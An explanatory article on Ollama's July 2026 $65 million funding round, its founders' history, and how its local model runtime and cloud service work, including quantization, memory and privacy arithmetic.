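# Ollama's $65 million Series B and the business of running open AI models

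## What is Ollama, and what did it announce in July 2026?

Ollama is free software that downloads an AI language model and runs it on the user's own computer. Its maker, also named Ollama, is based in Palo Alto, California, and sells access to larger models that run in data centres, a service it calls its cloud. On 9 July 2026 the company's founders, Jeff Morgan and Michael Chiang, announced in a blog post, Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026), that it had raised $88 million since its founding and that 8.9 million developers were using the software. The total included $65 million in new funding from a group of venture capital investors led by the American firm Theory Ventures.

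The $65 million round is small by the standards of AI finance in 2026. US venture spending for the year so far had reached a record $412.7 billion, more than 6,000 times as much, according to the Fortune newsletter that listed the deal the next day (Garfinkle, 2026). Ollama's business is running models that other companies build and give away, so its prospects depend on how many people want to run such models and whether any of them will pay for help.

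### Open weights, inference and tokens

In practice, a language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers set them by training, in which a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model predicts text well. A model is trained once or a few times, then run whenever someone asks it a question. Running it to get output is called inference, and the software that loads the weights into memory and runs the model is called a runtime. Ollama is a runtime with many added features that make it easier to use.

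Models read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. During inference, they generate tokens one at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then the runtime picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Each new token requires another round of arithmetic with the weights, which is why the industry measures usage in tokens and often charges by the token.

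An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Examples include DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, all from Chinese companies, as well as Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on the servers of the developer or a host it has licensed, and customers send in text and get text back. Someone who has the weights can keep using the same model for years, alter it, and keep every document on their own machine, but they need hardware powerful enough to run it.

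Open source and open weights are different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Software is open source when its developers publish the code under a licence that lets anyone read, change and share it. Ollama's own program qualifies because it carries the MIT licence, one of the most permissive. Many of the models it runs do not qualify, at least on a strict reading. Their developers release the weights but withhold the training data, and often the training code too, so an outsider can use and adjust the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. *Ollama in its US$65-million Series B financing* (2026), by the company's law firm Osler, correctly describes an "open-source" tool for running "open-weight" models.

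### From Kitematic to Ollama

Morgan and Chiang are both Canadian and met at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, according to *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run open-source AI* (Scott, 2026). They started their first company, Kitematic, in July 2013 with a third founder, Sean Li. Its original product let programmers quickly set up a working environment, such as for a weekend hackathon, but it did not sell. Mike Kirkup, who ran the university's start-up programme, told Communitech, a technology hub in the Waterloo region, that developers "weren't willing to pay for it".

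The founders tried again with a tool for companies that wanted to put up quick demonstrations of their products. They released a test version in October 2013, and it had over 1,000 users within a week, according to the University of Waterloo. After some trouble following the launch, the team listened to those users and turned the cloud product into an open-source desktop program.

That program made it easy to use Docker, software that packs an application together with everything it needs into a "container" so that it runs the same way on any machine. Docker was awkward to install on a Mac in 2015. Kitematic installed it automatically and replaced typed commands with windows and buttons. When Docker's maker, also called Docker, announced that it was buying Kitematic, it said the project had collected 2,600 stars (a kind of public bookmark) in under six months on GitHub, the site where programmers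 share code. eWeek's *Docker Acquires Kitematic for Desktop Container Deployment Technology* (2015) dates the purchase to 12 March 2015. The parties did not disclose the price. Kitematic had started with a prize from a Waterloo competition and had taken no venture money before the sale.

Inside Docker, the founders' work became Docker Desktop, which launched in 2016 and which, they say, more than ten million developers now use. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* describes Ollama as doing the same for AI by taking something powerful and free and hiding the difficult setup. But Ollama has moved in the opposite direction from Kitematic, which left the cloud to become a free desktop tool before Docker bought it. Ollama began as a free desktop tool and has since added a cloud service that it needs people to pay for, so the founders again face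 the problem they ran into in 2013.

The July announcement left out what Morgan and Chiang worked on between the two companies. Y Combinator's *Ollama*, an entry in the Californian start-up programme's company directory, places Ollama in the winter 2021 group, but the Ollama software would not exist for another two years. Morgan and Chiang went through the programme with a product named Infra. Technovangelist's *infra*, an account by an early employee who joined them that year from the software company Datadog, says Infra was meant to simplify access control in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many servers. It helped a company control which employees could do what. The team worked on it for about a year and found the market too small. They moved on to Keypair, which distributed the digital keys that engineers use to log in to servers remotely, but found that fewer and fewer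 companies let their engineers log in that way.

Ollama grew out of Morgan's instruction to the staff to use AI tools to get more done. They liked the idea of running a model locally but thought the existing programs for it were terrible. A few weeks before the team was due at two trade events, a colleague named Patrick began writing an AI tool of their own. Some of the design carried over from the earlier work, in particular the idea of storing things in layers in a central library, much as Docker does. This account is one person's recollection, written down years later, so some details may be misremembered. It fits the Y Combinator date and explains how the company could join a start-up programme two years before its product came out.

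Ollama released its first version on 8 July 2023, about three years before it announced the funding. According to Morgan and Chiang, capable open models had begun to appear that anyone could download for free, but few people could get them to work. The company started in Toronto and later moved to California because, Morgan told Scott, "the Bay Area is the epicentre of AI". In July 2026 it had 14 employees.

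### The Series B

Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies and make money if a company later lists on a stock exchange or is sold. Companies sell these shares in rounds, usually a seed round or two, then a Series A, a Series B and so on. A round's name shows its place in the order but gives little indication of its size. In January 2026 Inferact, a start-up from the people behind the open-source server runtime vLLM, closed what it called a seed round of $150 million, according to *Inferact Announces $150 Million Seed Financing* (2026) by Cooley, the law firm that advised it. That is more than Ollama has raised in total. In a typical round, one investor leads by negotiating the price and terms, and the others join on those terms.

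Theory Ventures led this round through its general partner Tomasz Tunguz. In his announcement, Tunguz recalled knocking on a door in Palo Alto after he noticed a small llama icon on it, and remembering how much he liked the product. He wrote that he now runs open models on his own machine for 70 to 80 per cent of his work. He plainly uses the software, but since July he has also been an investor who stands to gain if more people use it, and both facts bear on how much weight to give his praise.

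The other participants that Ollama (2026) named in its press release are Benchmark, 8VC, Y Combinator, Pace Capital, 49 Palms and GTMFund, along with unspecified "other investors and angels" (angels are individuals who invest their own money). SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026) has the same list, as does Osler, whose lawyers worked on the deal. According to Scott, Theory was a new investor, while Benchmark, Y Combinator and GTMFund already held shares. Scott also lists Garage Capital, a fund from Kitchener-Waterloo, as an existing backer that invested in the Series B. Ollama did not name Garage Capital in its list for the round, but it could well be one of the "other investors".

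Morgan and Chiang's blog post has a longer list of better-known investors, covering the people and funds behind the whole $88 million. It includes Solomon Hykes, who founded Docker; Aaron Katz, who heads the database company ClickHouse; Spencer Kimball, a co-founder of the database company Cockroach Labs; Quinn Slack, chief executive of Amp; Marianna Tessel, who sits on Cisco's board; and Michael Montano, formerly head of engineering at Twitter. Ollama has not published when each of them invested, so Hykes, for example, may have invested years ago rather than in the Series B. His investment is still notable because it is the second time he has backed Morgan and Chiang, whose earlier product, Kitematic, was bought by Docker.

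In its press release, Ollama gave three purposes for the money: its product and open-source community, more computing capacity for the cloud, and "key hires". The founders wrote in their post that they want models to run partly on the user's machine and partly in the cloud without the user noticing, to support new open models on the day of release, and to open the cloud to whole teams. Nobody has said how the $65 million will be divided among these aims. The round works out at about $4.6 million for each of the 14 employees, which would take a long time to spend on salaries unless the company plans to become many times larger. This suggests that much of the money may go to graphics processors, the chips that do most AI inference, which are expensive and which Ollama would have little need to buy if it expected to keep making only free desktop software.

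Peter Fenton, the Benchmark partner on Ollama's board, expects open-weight models to produce most of the world's tokens within two years, which gives the investors a larger reason to want that capacity built.

### The earlier $23 million

Ollama's $65 million Series B in July 2026 brought its total funding to $88 million. The round is nearly three times as large as all its earlier rounds combined, which totaled $23 million.

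The public record of that $23 million is incomplete. Ollama confirmed in the press release that Benchmark led its Series A and that Fenton joined the board as part of the round, but gave no date or amount. BMC's *Ollama*, a page of personal notes and not a strong source, records a $125,000 investment by Y Combinator in 2021. Ollama has not said how much of the remaining sum, almost $22.9 million, came from the Series A.

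Some of the $23 million may be seed money from the Infra period. Morgan and Chiang already had employees in 2021, who worked on Infra and then on Keypair before Ollama existed. The $88 million is the total for the company, not the product, so it would include any money invested in a Kubernetes tool. But nearly all of the $23 million could equally have come from the Series A. The $23 million total is reliable because it follows from two figures the company published, but the company has published no breakdown, so any split between the Series A and other investments would be a guess.

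### What the company did not disclose

Ollama did not publish its valuation, its revenue, or the share of the company that the new investors received, and private companies seldom have to. These omissions matter because the size of a round does not show what a company is worth, though readers often assume it does.

If all the money goes into new shares, a company's value after a funding round equals the amount invested divided by the fraction of the company that the investors receive. For example, if the Series B investors received 20 per cent of Ollama for their $65 million, the company would be worth $325 million. If they received 5 per cent, it would be worth $1.3 billion. The amount invested is not enough on its own to work out either the fraction or the valuation.

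Other companies' rounds don't narrow it down much either. GC AI, which makes software for company lawyers, raised a $60 million Series B in November 2025 at a valuation of $555 million (Adusumilli, 2025, *GC AI Raises $60m Series B Led by Scale Venture, Northzone*). In the same month, Gamma (2025), which makes presentation software, announced a $68 million Series B at a valuation of $2.1 billion, nearly four times GC AI's.

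| Company and round | Raised | Valuation | Raised as a share of valuation | What $65 million would imply at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferact, seed, January 2026 | $150 million | $800 million | 18.8% | about $350 million |
| GC AI, Series B, November 2025 | $60 million | $555 million | 10.8% | about $600 million |
| Gamma, Series B, November 2025 | $68 million | $2.1 billion | 3.2% | about $2 billion |

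The figures in the last column are arithmetic, not estimates of Ollama's value. They range from about $350 million to about $2 billion across just three recent deals, one of them by a company in the same line of work.

Part of Gamma's round was a secondary sale, in which investors bought existing shares from early employees. The money from such a sale goes to the sellers rather than the company. Ollama has not said whether its round included a secondary sale. If it did, the company received less than $65 million to spend on computing and hiring.

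Even a published valuation would tend to overstate the company's worth. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees receive anything if the company sells for a disappointing price. The usual valuation multiplies the price of the newest, best-protected shares by the total number of shares, including ordinary shares, which are usually worth less.

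Ollama published counts of users, installs and integrations, and a growth rate for its cloud, but revenue would be a better measure of the business. SiliconANGLE reported that cloud subscriptions run up to $100 a month, though the company has not said how many people have bought one. When Gamma announced its round, it also said its subscriptions were bringing in more than $100 million a year, so outsiders could compare that with its $2.1 billion valuation.

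## How does Ollama run a model on a person's own computer?

To use Ollama, a person enters a command such as `ollama run gemma4` in a terminal, a window for typed commands. If Google's Gemma 4 is not yet on the computer, Ollama downloads it, which can take several minutes. Then a prompt appears and the user can start chatting.

Ollama uses two programs to run a model. The command starts a small client, which displays text and passes what the user types to a server running in the background on the same machine. The server, which here just means a program that answers requests from other programs, stores the models, loads them into memory and returns the replies.

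### From a name to files on disk

A model's full name has several parts, but most people type only one. Ollama (2024) fills in the others with defaults set in its code, so `gemma4` becomes `registry.ollama.ai/library/gemma4:latest`. The first part is the address of Ollama's registry, an online store of model files. The part after the colon is a tag, which identifies a version of the model, usually by size or format. For example, `gemma4:12b-mlx` is a 12-billion-parameter version for Macs.

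The server first fetches a manifest, a short list of the files that make up the model. These include the weights, which account for nearly all of the download, and small files for the template, settings and licence. Ollama (2026) calls these files layers in its code index for version 0.30.8. Ollama names each one on disk after its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the file's contents. The fingerprint changes if even one bit of the file changes, so the server can detect a damaged download and skip any file it already has. Two models that differ only in their settings can share one copy of the weights. On a Mac, the files go into the folder `.ollama/models`, according to Ollama's *FAQ*.

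### The template and the settings

A language model only continues text. To make one hold a conversation, its developers train it on transcripts in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Different families of models use different markers, and the template puts the user's message between the right ones. With the wrong markers, even a good model may ramble or start writing the user's side of the conversation. The template also has a slot for a system message, which holds standing instructions such as a role or a tone.

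Most of the settings control how the runtime picks each token from the probabilities the model has computed. Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* lists the defaults. A "top-k" of 40 keeps only the 40 likeliest tokens, and a "top-p" of 0.9 narrows these to the likeliest ones that together hold about 90 per cent of the probability. The default temperature of 0.8 shifts the odds slightly towards the likelier tokens, and higher values make the output more varied. The runtime then draws one token at random using these odds. It stops generating when the model produces a preset piece of text, usually the marker that ends its turn.

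Publishers can package their own settings with a model, and users can change them in a Modelfile, a short text file that names a base model and lists the changes. Three or four lines are enough to make a version with the same weights but a different system message and a lower temperature.

### What comes from llama.cpp, from Apple and from Ollama

Ollama wrote the registry, the storage system and the server. It relies on two outside projects for the arithmetic of inference, and which one it uses depends mostly on the format of the model file.

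The first is llama.cpp, an open-source runtime started by the programmer Georgi Gerganov. It runs on many kinds of processor and uses a file format called GGUF, which stores a model's weights together with a description of the model. When a user runs a GGUF model, Ollama starts llama.cpp's web server, llama-server, as a separate process and passes requests to it. GGUF models make up most of what people download through Ollama, according to InsiderLLM's *Ollama quietly changed how your Mac runs models* (2026), so llama.cpp does the inference for most users.

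The second is MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework for its own chips. In most desktop PCs with a separate graphics card, the graphics processor (GPU) has its own memory, and the computer has to copy a model's weights into it. On Apple's chips the GPU and the main processor (CPU) share memory, as *MLX* (2026) explains, and Apple designed the framework around this. Ollama uses MLX for models in safetensors, another common format. MLX supplies basic operations such as multiplying large tables of numbers, but Ollama's programmers wrote the code that combines these operations into a Gemma, Qwen or Llama model. They have therefore written much more of the inference software for MLX models than for GGUF ones.

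| Job | GGUF model | MLX model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding, downloading and storing files | Ollama | Ollama |
| Code for each family of models | llama.cpp | Ollama |
| Arithmetic on the processor | llama.cpp | Apple's MLX |
| API for other programs | Ollama | Ollama |

This division is recent. The MLX engine that Ollama previewed in March 2026 supported only Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and needed a Mac with more than 32 GB of memory, according to MacRumors' *Ollama Now Runs Faster on Macs Thanks to Apple's MLX Framework* (2026). In June, version 0.30 broadened support for GGUF models through llama.cpp. By November, some new models were reaching Macs first. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026), a copy of the company's notes, lists Inkling 2 Mini, a model from the American company Thinking Machines, as available only on Apple's chips, with PC support to follow. Ollama was still updating both llama.cpp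 and MLX that month. MLX can also run on Nvidia GPUs under Linux, but Ollama's *Development* guide treats that as optional.

Before loading a model, Ollama compares the memory it needs with the memory available on each GPU. If the model fits on one GPU, Ollama loads it there, because moving data between GPUs takes time. If it doesn't, Ollama spreads it across all of them. If the GPUs together don't have enough memory, Ollama puts part of the model in the computer's main memory, and the CPU runs that part. The command `ollama ps` shows the split, for example 48 per cent on the CPU and 52 per cent on the GPU. According to Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026), version 0.30 turned on Vulkan, a graphics interface that works with several makers' chips, so more AMD and Intel GPUs work without extra software.

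### Quantization and how much memory a model needs

The space a model's weights take up follows from a short formula:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8**

Developers usually release weights as 16-bit numbers. At that precision, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB, which is all the memory many laptops have. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4.5 bits per weight, the same model needs about 4.5 GB, and one with 400 billion parameters needs about 225 GB.

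Q4_0, one of llama.cpp's simpler formats, divides weights into blocks of 32. It stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, which takes four bits, and stores one 16-bit number per block, called the scale. Each block therefore takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight. To recover approximate weights, llama.cpp multiplies the whole numbers by the scale. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0327 is 3.27 times the scale. Rounded to the nearest whole number, it is stored as 3 and recovered as 0.03, so the remaining 0.0027 is permanently lost.

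Small blocks limit the damage from unusually large weights. A large weight needs a large scale, which makes the rounding coarser for every other weight that shares that scale. In a block of 32, only 31 other weights are affected. Newer formats, whose names contain a K, use blocks of 256 weights divided into smaller groups, each with its own scale. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) notes that, under the usual mathematical approximation, removing one bit makes the average squared error about four times as large, so errors grow quickly at low bit counts.

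Real files are close to the size the formula predicts. Ollama lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 at 4.7 GB and the 405-billion-parameter version at 231 GB. Both files are slightly larger than the formula predicts at 4.5 bits, partly because llama.cpp keeps some especially sensitive weights at higher precision.

To find out how much this reduces accuracy, Kurt made 13 quantized versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from a single 16-bit file and gave them all the same five tests. He ran them on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and 96 cores in total. The original averaged 69.5 points. The smallest 3-bit version, with a file 77 per cent smaller, averaged 65.5. A slightly larger 3-bit version, 73 per cent smaller than the original, averaged 68.8.

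| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Size reduction | Average of five tests | School maths problems | Choosing a sensible ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | none | 69.5 | 77.6 | 72.5 |
| 3-bit, large (Q3_K_L) | 73% | 68.8 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| 3-bit, medium (Q3_K_M) | 75% | 68.1 | 73.2 | 73.4 |
| 3-bit, small (Q3_K_S) | 77% | 65.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 |

The loss varied more between tests than the averages show. Scores on HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible ending for a short passage, barely moved and in two cases rose a little. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps, the smallest version lost more than nine points. An error in one step can spoil all the later ones, which is a reason for caution with agents, because they also work through many steps. A 4-bit version should normally lose less than these 3-bit ones. However, the results come from one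 fairly small model, and others may react differently.

How a format uses its bits matters as well as how many it uses. In June 2026 Ollama (2026) added Mac support for NVFP4, a 4-bit format from Nvidia. It tested the format on Gemma 4 12B by measuring perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a sample of text. NVFP4 raised perplexity above that of the 16-bit weights by roughly half as much as Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format. This was the company's own test of a feature it was promoting, and perplexity is only a rough guide to how well a model does useful work.

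Most users never have to quantize models themselves because the registry has ready-made quantized versions. Ollama does not quantize GGUF files on import, so anyone who wants a smaller one must first quantize it with a separate tool, such as llama.cpp's llama-quantize.

### The key-value cache

Besides its weights, a model keeps a key-value cache in memory. The model processes text through a series of layers, and in each layer it computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. It compares later tokens with the earlier keys to find which parts of the text are relevant to them, then draws on the matching values. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the runtime computes them once and stores them in the cache. Without the cache, the runtime would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

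For an ordinary model, the size of the cache is:

**bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number**

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. Heads are separate sets of keys and values within a layer, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. With 32 layers, 8 heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes, so 32,768 tokens take about 4.3 GB. That is almost as much as the 4.5 GB of weights in the 8-billion-parameter example.

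A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can use at once. Ollama sets a default, but its documentation is inconsistent about the number. The *Context length* page gives about 4,000 tokens for computers with less than 24 GiB of GPU memory, 32,000 for those with up to 48 GiB and 256,000 above that. The FAQ gives 4,096 for all computers, and the Modelfile reference gives 2,048. Users can check the context length in use with `ollama ps`.

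A context of 4,096 tokens holds about 3,000 English words, enough for a short chat but far too little for a coding agent, which has to keep track of instructions, source files and the results of its earlier steps. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 tokens for agents, coding tools and web search. In the example above, a cache that long would take 8.4 GB, nearly twice as much as the weights.

Quantization can shrink the cache too. Storing it in 8 bits halves its size, usually with no noticeable effect on quality, according to Ollama. Using 4 bits cuts it to a quarter, but the loss in quality may become noticeable in long contexts. Some newer models also save memory by having many of their layers use only recent tokens.

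A cache can also save time between requests. Each time an agent uses a tool, it sends the model the whole transcript again. If the new request begins with the same text as the last one, the runtime can reuse the cache and process only the new part. Reuse often fails, for example when an agent drops the model's reasoning from the transcript or hands part of the job to a second agent. Since June 2026, Ollama's MLX engine has saved snapshots of the model's state at points where a conversation is likely to resume or branch, so it can go back to one instead of starting again.

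### Why memory limits speed

An ordinary model uses all of its weights for each token it produces, and the processor has to read them from memory every time. The processor does very little arithmetic with each weight, so when one person is chatting with a model, it usually spends much of its time waiting for data. Speed therefore depends largely on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. Dividing bandwidth by the amount of data read per token gives the maximum number of tokens per second.

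A recent ordinary laptop typically reads memory at 100 GB per second, so a model with 4.5 GB of weights can produce at most about 22 tokens, or roughly 17 English words, a second. That is faster than most people read. At 16 bits per weight, the same model would reach only about 6 tokens a second, so quantization makes a model faster as well as smaller. Long conversations slow the model down because the processor has to read the cache too. With a full 4.3 GB cache, the limit falls to about 11 tokens a second.

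The same arithmetic shows why splitting a model between GPU and CPU slows it down. Suppose the GPU's memory delivers 500 GB per second and main memory delivers 50. If all 4.5 GB of weights fit on the GPU, reading them takes 9 milliseconds, which limits the model to about 111 tokens a second. If half of the weights are in main memory, reading that half alone takes 45 milliseconds, and the limit drops to about 20 tokens a second.

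Unlike an answer, which the model generates token by token, a prompt has all its tokens available from the start. The runtime can process many of them each time it reads the weights, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the processor can calculate. This is why a computer may be slow to start answering a question about a long document but then write the answer at a good pace.

A model can also produce more than one token from each reading of its weights. A small, fast model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks all the guesses in a single reading of its weights and keeps the ones it accepts. This works well for code because so much of it is predictable. Ollama introduced a version called multi-token prediction on Macs in release 0.31 and reported speeds up to 90 per cent higher with coding agents, measured on the Aider polyglot benchmark,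 a set of programming exercises.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Some models partly avoid the bandwidth problem by using only a fraction of their weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The choice can change with every token, so all the experts have to be in memory even though most are idle at any moment.

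A mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters might use only 3 billion of them for each token. At 4.5 bits per weight, it needs 16.9 GB of memory, the same as any other model with 30 billion parameters. But the processor reads only about 1.7 GB per token, so at 100 GB per second the limit is about 59 tokens a second. For a dense model of the same size, which uses all of its weights for each token, the limit is about 6. The mixture-of-experts model is even faster than the dense model with 8 billion parameters, though it needs almost four times as much memory.

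Real speeds are lower because the processor also has to read the cache and do other work, and memory needs are higher. Ollama advises at least 24 GB of GPU memory, and more for long contexts, to run Qwen 3 Coder, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Ollama added Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26 billion parameters, 5.4 billion of them active. It takes up about 20 GB on a Mac, or about 6 bits per parameter. It scores 79.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real problems in software projects, so a model that fits on a well-equipped laptop can now do serious programming work. Because its layers are "looped", it does more computation per token than its size suggests, and the simple formula may overestimate its speed.

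### What the speed tests found

Good measurements of Ollama's own speed are harder to find. *Production-Grade Local LLM Inference on Apple Silicon* (Rajesh, Jodhpurkar and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of running models on a Mac Studio desktop computer with an M2 Ultra chip and 192 GB of memory. The tests mainly used a 3-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with prompts of 1,000 to 100,000 tokens and ten trials of each combination. MLX was fastest at about 230 tokens a second. llama.cpp reached about 150 with short prompts, and Ollama only 20 to 40.

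The result for Ollama looks terrible, but other figures in the same paper contradict it. Rajesh and colleagues also report gaps of 9 to 14 milliseconds between Ollama's tokens, which would mean 71 to 111 tokens a second. They say Ollama took more than 50 seconds to start replying to a 100,000-token prompt in one place, and 2.1 seconds in another. They also report that MLC-LLM, one of the other runtimes, produced about 190 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, which seems physically impossible. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 6 GB at that precision, so the chip would have had to read about 1,140 GB per second, and Apple rates the M2 Ultra at 800. The tests also used Ollama 0.10.1, which came out long before the MLX engine. They are poor evidence of how fast Ollama was in 2025, let alone now.

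The evidence that MLX is faster than llama.cpp on Macs is stronger. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) presents vllm-mlx, a server built on MLX, and reports that it generated text 21 to 87 per cent faster than llama.cpp on Apple's chips, in tests that included Meta's small Llama 3.2 models. The developers were testing their own software, which is not Ollama, but the result helps explain why Ollama would support a second engine.

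In Ollama's own tests on an Nvidia RTX 5090, a powerful graphics card, version 0.30 ran a 4-bit Gemma 4 26B model up to 20 per cent faster than an earlier version. A few days later, the company reported another gain of up to 20 per cent for its MLX engine on Macs, averaged over ten runs with a prompt of 8,300 tokens. Both figures are best cases, so many users will have seen smaller gains.

### Answering other programs

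People often use Ollama through other programs instead of its chat prompt. These programs send requests to Ollama's server at `http://localhost:11434`. "Localhost" means the same computer, and 11434 is the port, a number that directs a message to the right program. A program sends the name of a model and some text, and the server returns the reply a piece at a time as the model generates it. Using a local model doesn't require a password or account. Ollama says it does not see the prompts or answers of people who run models this way.

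The server also accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use for their own models, so many existing programs can switch to a local model once the user changes the address they send requests to. Some of these programs require an API key, a kind of password, but the user can enter any text because Ollama ignores it. A single command, `ollama launch claude`, sets up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to use an open-weight model instead of Claude. Ollama doesn't support every feature of these formats. As of May 2026, for example, its version of the Anthropic format could not accept PDF files or force a model to use a particular tool.

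Requests for cloud models go through the same server, which forwards them to a data centre. For local models, the server keeps the weights in memory for five minutes after the last request so that the next reply can start quickly, then frees the space. If requests arrive faster than it can handle them, it holds up to 512 in a queue and rejects the rest. By default, only programs on the same computer can reach the server. Users can open it to other machines by changing one setting, but doing so carelessly creates security risks.

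### What an ordinary laptop can run

On a laptop with 16 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 100 GB per second, the operating system, a browser and a few other programs need several gigabytes, which leaves perhaps 10 GB for a model and its cache. The table applies the formulas above to this laptop at 4.5 bits per weight. The last column is a rough judgement that allows for other programs and a modest context.

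| Model | Memory for weights | Highest speed at 100 GB/s | Laptop memory needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, dense | 4.5 GB | 22 tokens a second | 16 GB |
| 14 billion, dense | 7.9 GB | 13 tokens a second | 16 GB, with a short context |
| 30 billion, 3 billion active | 16.9 GB | 59 tokens a second | 32 GB |
| 65 billion, dense | 36.6 GB | 3 tokens a second | 64 GB |
| 400 billion, dense | 225 GB | 0.4 tokens a second | more than laptops offer |

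The 16 GB laptop can comfortably run a model with 8 billion parameters for chatting, summarising a few pages or writing short code. Running an agent is harder, even with the same model. With the 64,000-token context Ollama recommends, the weights and cache in the earlier example need about 13 GB, more than the laptop has available. An 8-bit cache reduces this to about 8.7 GB, which just fits, though the laptop would still take a while to process a long prompt.

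A computer with 32 GB of memory can run a much better choice of models, because mixture-of-experts models with around 30 billion parameters fit and run quickly. Adding memory alone helps less with large dense models, which run slowly even when they fit. Ripple Preview, a 65-billion-parameter coding model from Ricursive Intelligence that Ollama added in November 2026, would fit on a 64 GB laptop at 4.5 bits per parameter, but with a memory bandwidth of 100 GB per second it would produce fewer than three tokens a second. An agent would need about an hour to write 10,000 tokens.

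A laptop can't practically run the largest open-weight models. A dense model with 400 billion parameters would take more than two seconds to generate each token at this bandwidth, even if its 225 GB of weights could fit in the laptop's memory.

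## How does Ollama's cloud work, and how does the company earn money?

Ollama's desktop program is free, and people can run models on their own hardware without limit. The company earns money from its cloud, which runs models too large for most people's computers. One is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. Ollama's *Cloud models* lists it at 1.05 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up about 590 GB even at 4.5 bits each. Someone with an ordinary laptop can still use it through Ollama, because the laptop only has to send the question and display the answer.

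### From the laptop to the data centre and back

Ollama launched its cloud as a preview on 19 September 2025. Ollama's announcement, *Cloud models* (2025), gives the example `ollama run qwen3-coder:480b-cloud`, which starts a coding model from Alibaba with 480 billion parameters. The command looks the same as one for a local model except for the ending `-cloud`.

Unlike local models, cloud models require users to sign in first. The command `ollama signin` opens a browser on a desktop computer. On a remote server with no screen, it prints a web address to open on another machine, as datawookie.dev's *Ollama Cloud* (2026) shows. Signing in links the installed program to an Ollama account. The program then proves the user's identity to ollama.com automatically, according to Ollama's *Authentication* page.

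The user can then "pull" a cloud model like any other, but the weights stay in the data centre. The list of installed models shows a dash instead of the model's size. Other programs use the model by sending requests to the usual local address, `http://localhost:11434`. Ollama's local server forwards each request to ollama.com, a data centre runs the model, and the answer comes back by the same route. Often, the only change needed in the other program is the model's name.

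People who don't want to install anything can instead create an API key on Ollama's website and send requests straight to ollama.com. Ollama warns that these keys do not expire, so a stolen key keeps working until its owner revokes it.

As of late 2026, Ollama says its cloud models do not support structured outputs, which local models have supported since December 2024. This feature forces a reply into a fixed format, such as a form with a name, a date and an amount, so that another program can read it reliably. An invoice reader built around a local model could therefore break if its developer switches to the cloud. Ollama also retires cloud models as newer ones replace them, whereas a downloaded model stays on the user's disk until they delete it.

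Ollama's cloud models may be more precise than the heavily quantized ones most people run at home. According to Ollama's *Pricing* page, cloud models use the weights as their developers released them, sometimes in a format that suits newer Nvidia chips, such as the 4-bit NVFP4. Some developers release models in few bits to begin with, so the cloud version isn't always more precise.

### Who can see a cloud prompt

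When a model runs locally, the prompt stays on the user's machine, so Ollama has no copy to keep or hand over. With a cloud model, the prompt goes to somebody else's computer, and the user has to trust a promise about how it is handled. The founders blurred this difference when they wrote in their July post that users can "carry that same trust into the cloud".

Ollama's privacy promise is fairly strong. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026), last updated in March, commits the company to keeping prompts and replies no longer than it needs to answer the request, and never training models on them. On its pricing page, Ollama goes further and says it never logs them. The policy's wording is weaker, since it describes "technical measures designed to minimize retention" rather than promising no retention at all.

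Ollama does keep other information, which may include a user's IP address, approximate location, device, app version and number of requests, as well as account and billing details. None of this contains the text of a prompt, but it can show who used the service and when. The policy also allows Ollama to disclose personal information when the law requires it, or to investigate suspected fraud, threats to someone's safety or breaches of its rules. These exceptions matter less if Ollama deletes prompts as promised, because it can't disclose prompts it no longer has.

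Other companies handle the data too. Ollama works with NVIDIA Cloud Providers, Nvidia's term for firms that rent out computers containing its chips. Ollama doesn't name these firms on its pricing page, but says it prohibits them from keeping logs, retaining data or using it for training. Most of the computing takes place in the United States, but Ollama may send requests to Europe or Singapore when it needs more capacity. This could rule out the service for a hospital or government office that must keep its data in one country.

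Ollama's *Pricing* page from early 2026 promised encryption "in transit", which stops outsiders from reading a prompt on its way to the data centre. But an ordinary server has to decrypt the prompt before a model can process it, so users still have to trust whoever controls the server, who could in principle read or copy the prompt.

Some services use hardware to close this gap. The search company DuckDuckGo's chat service sends some requests to a host named Tinfoil, which processes them in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the operator can't look into. The models available this way include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Ollama's cloud also offers. Ollama's policy contains no equivalent guarantee, though the company knows about the problem. In June 2025 it publicised Secure Minions, a protocol from a Stanford research group for encrypted communication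 between a local model and a remote one.

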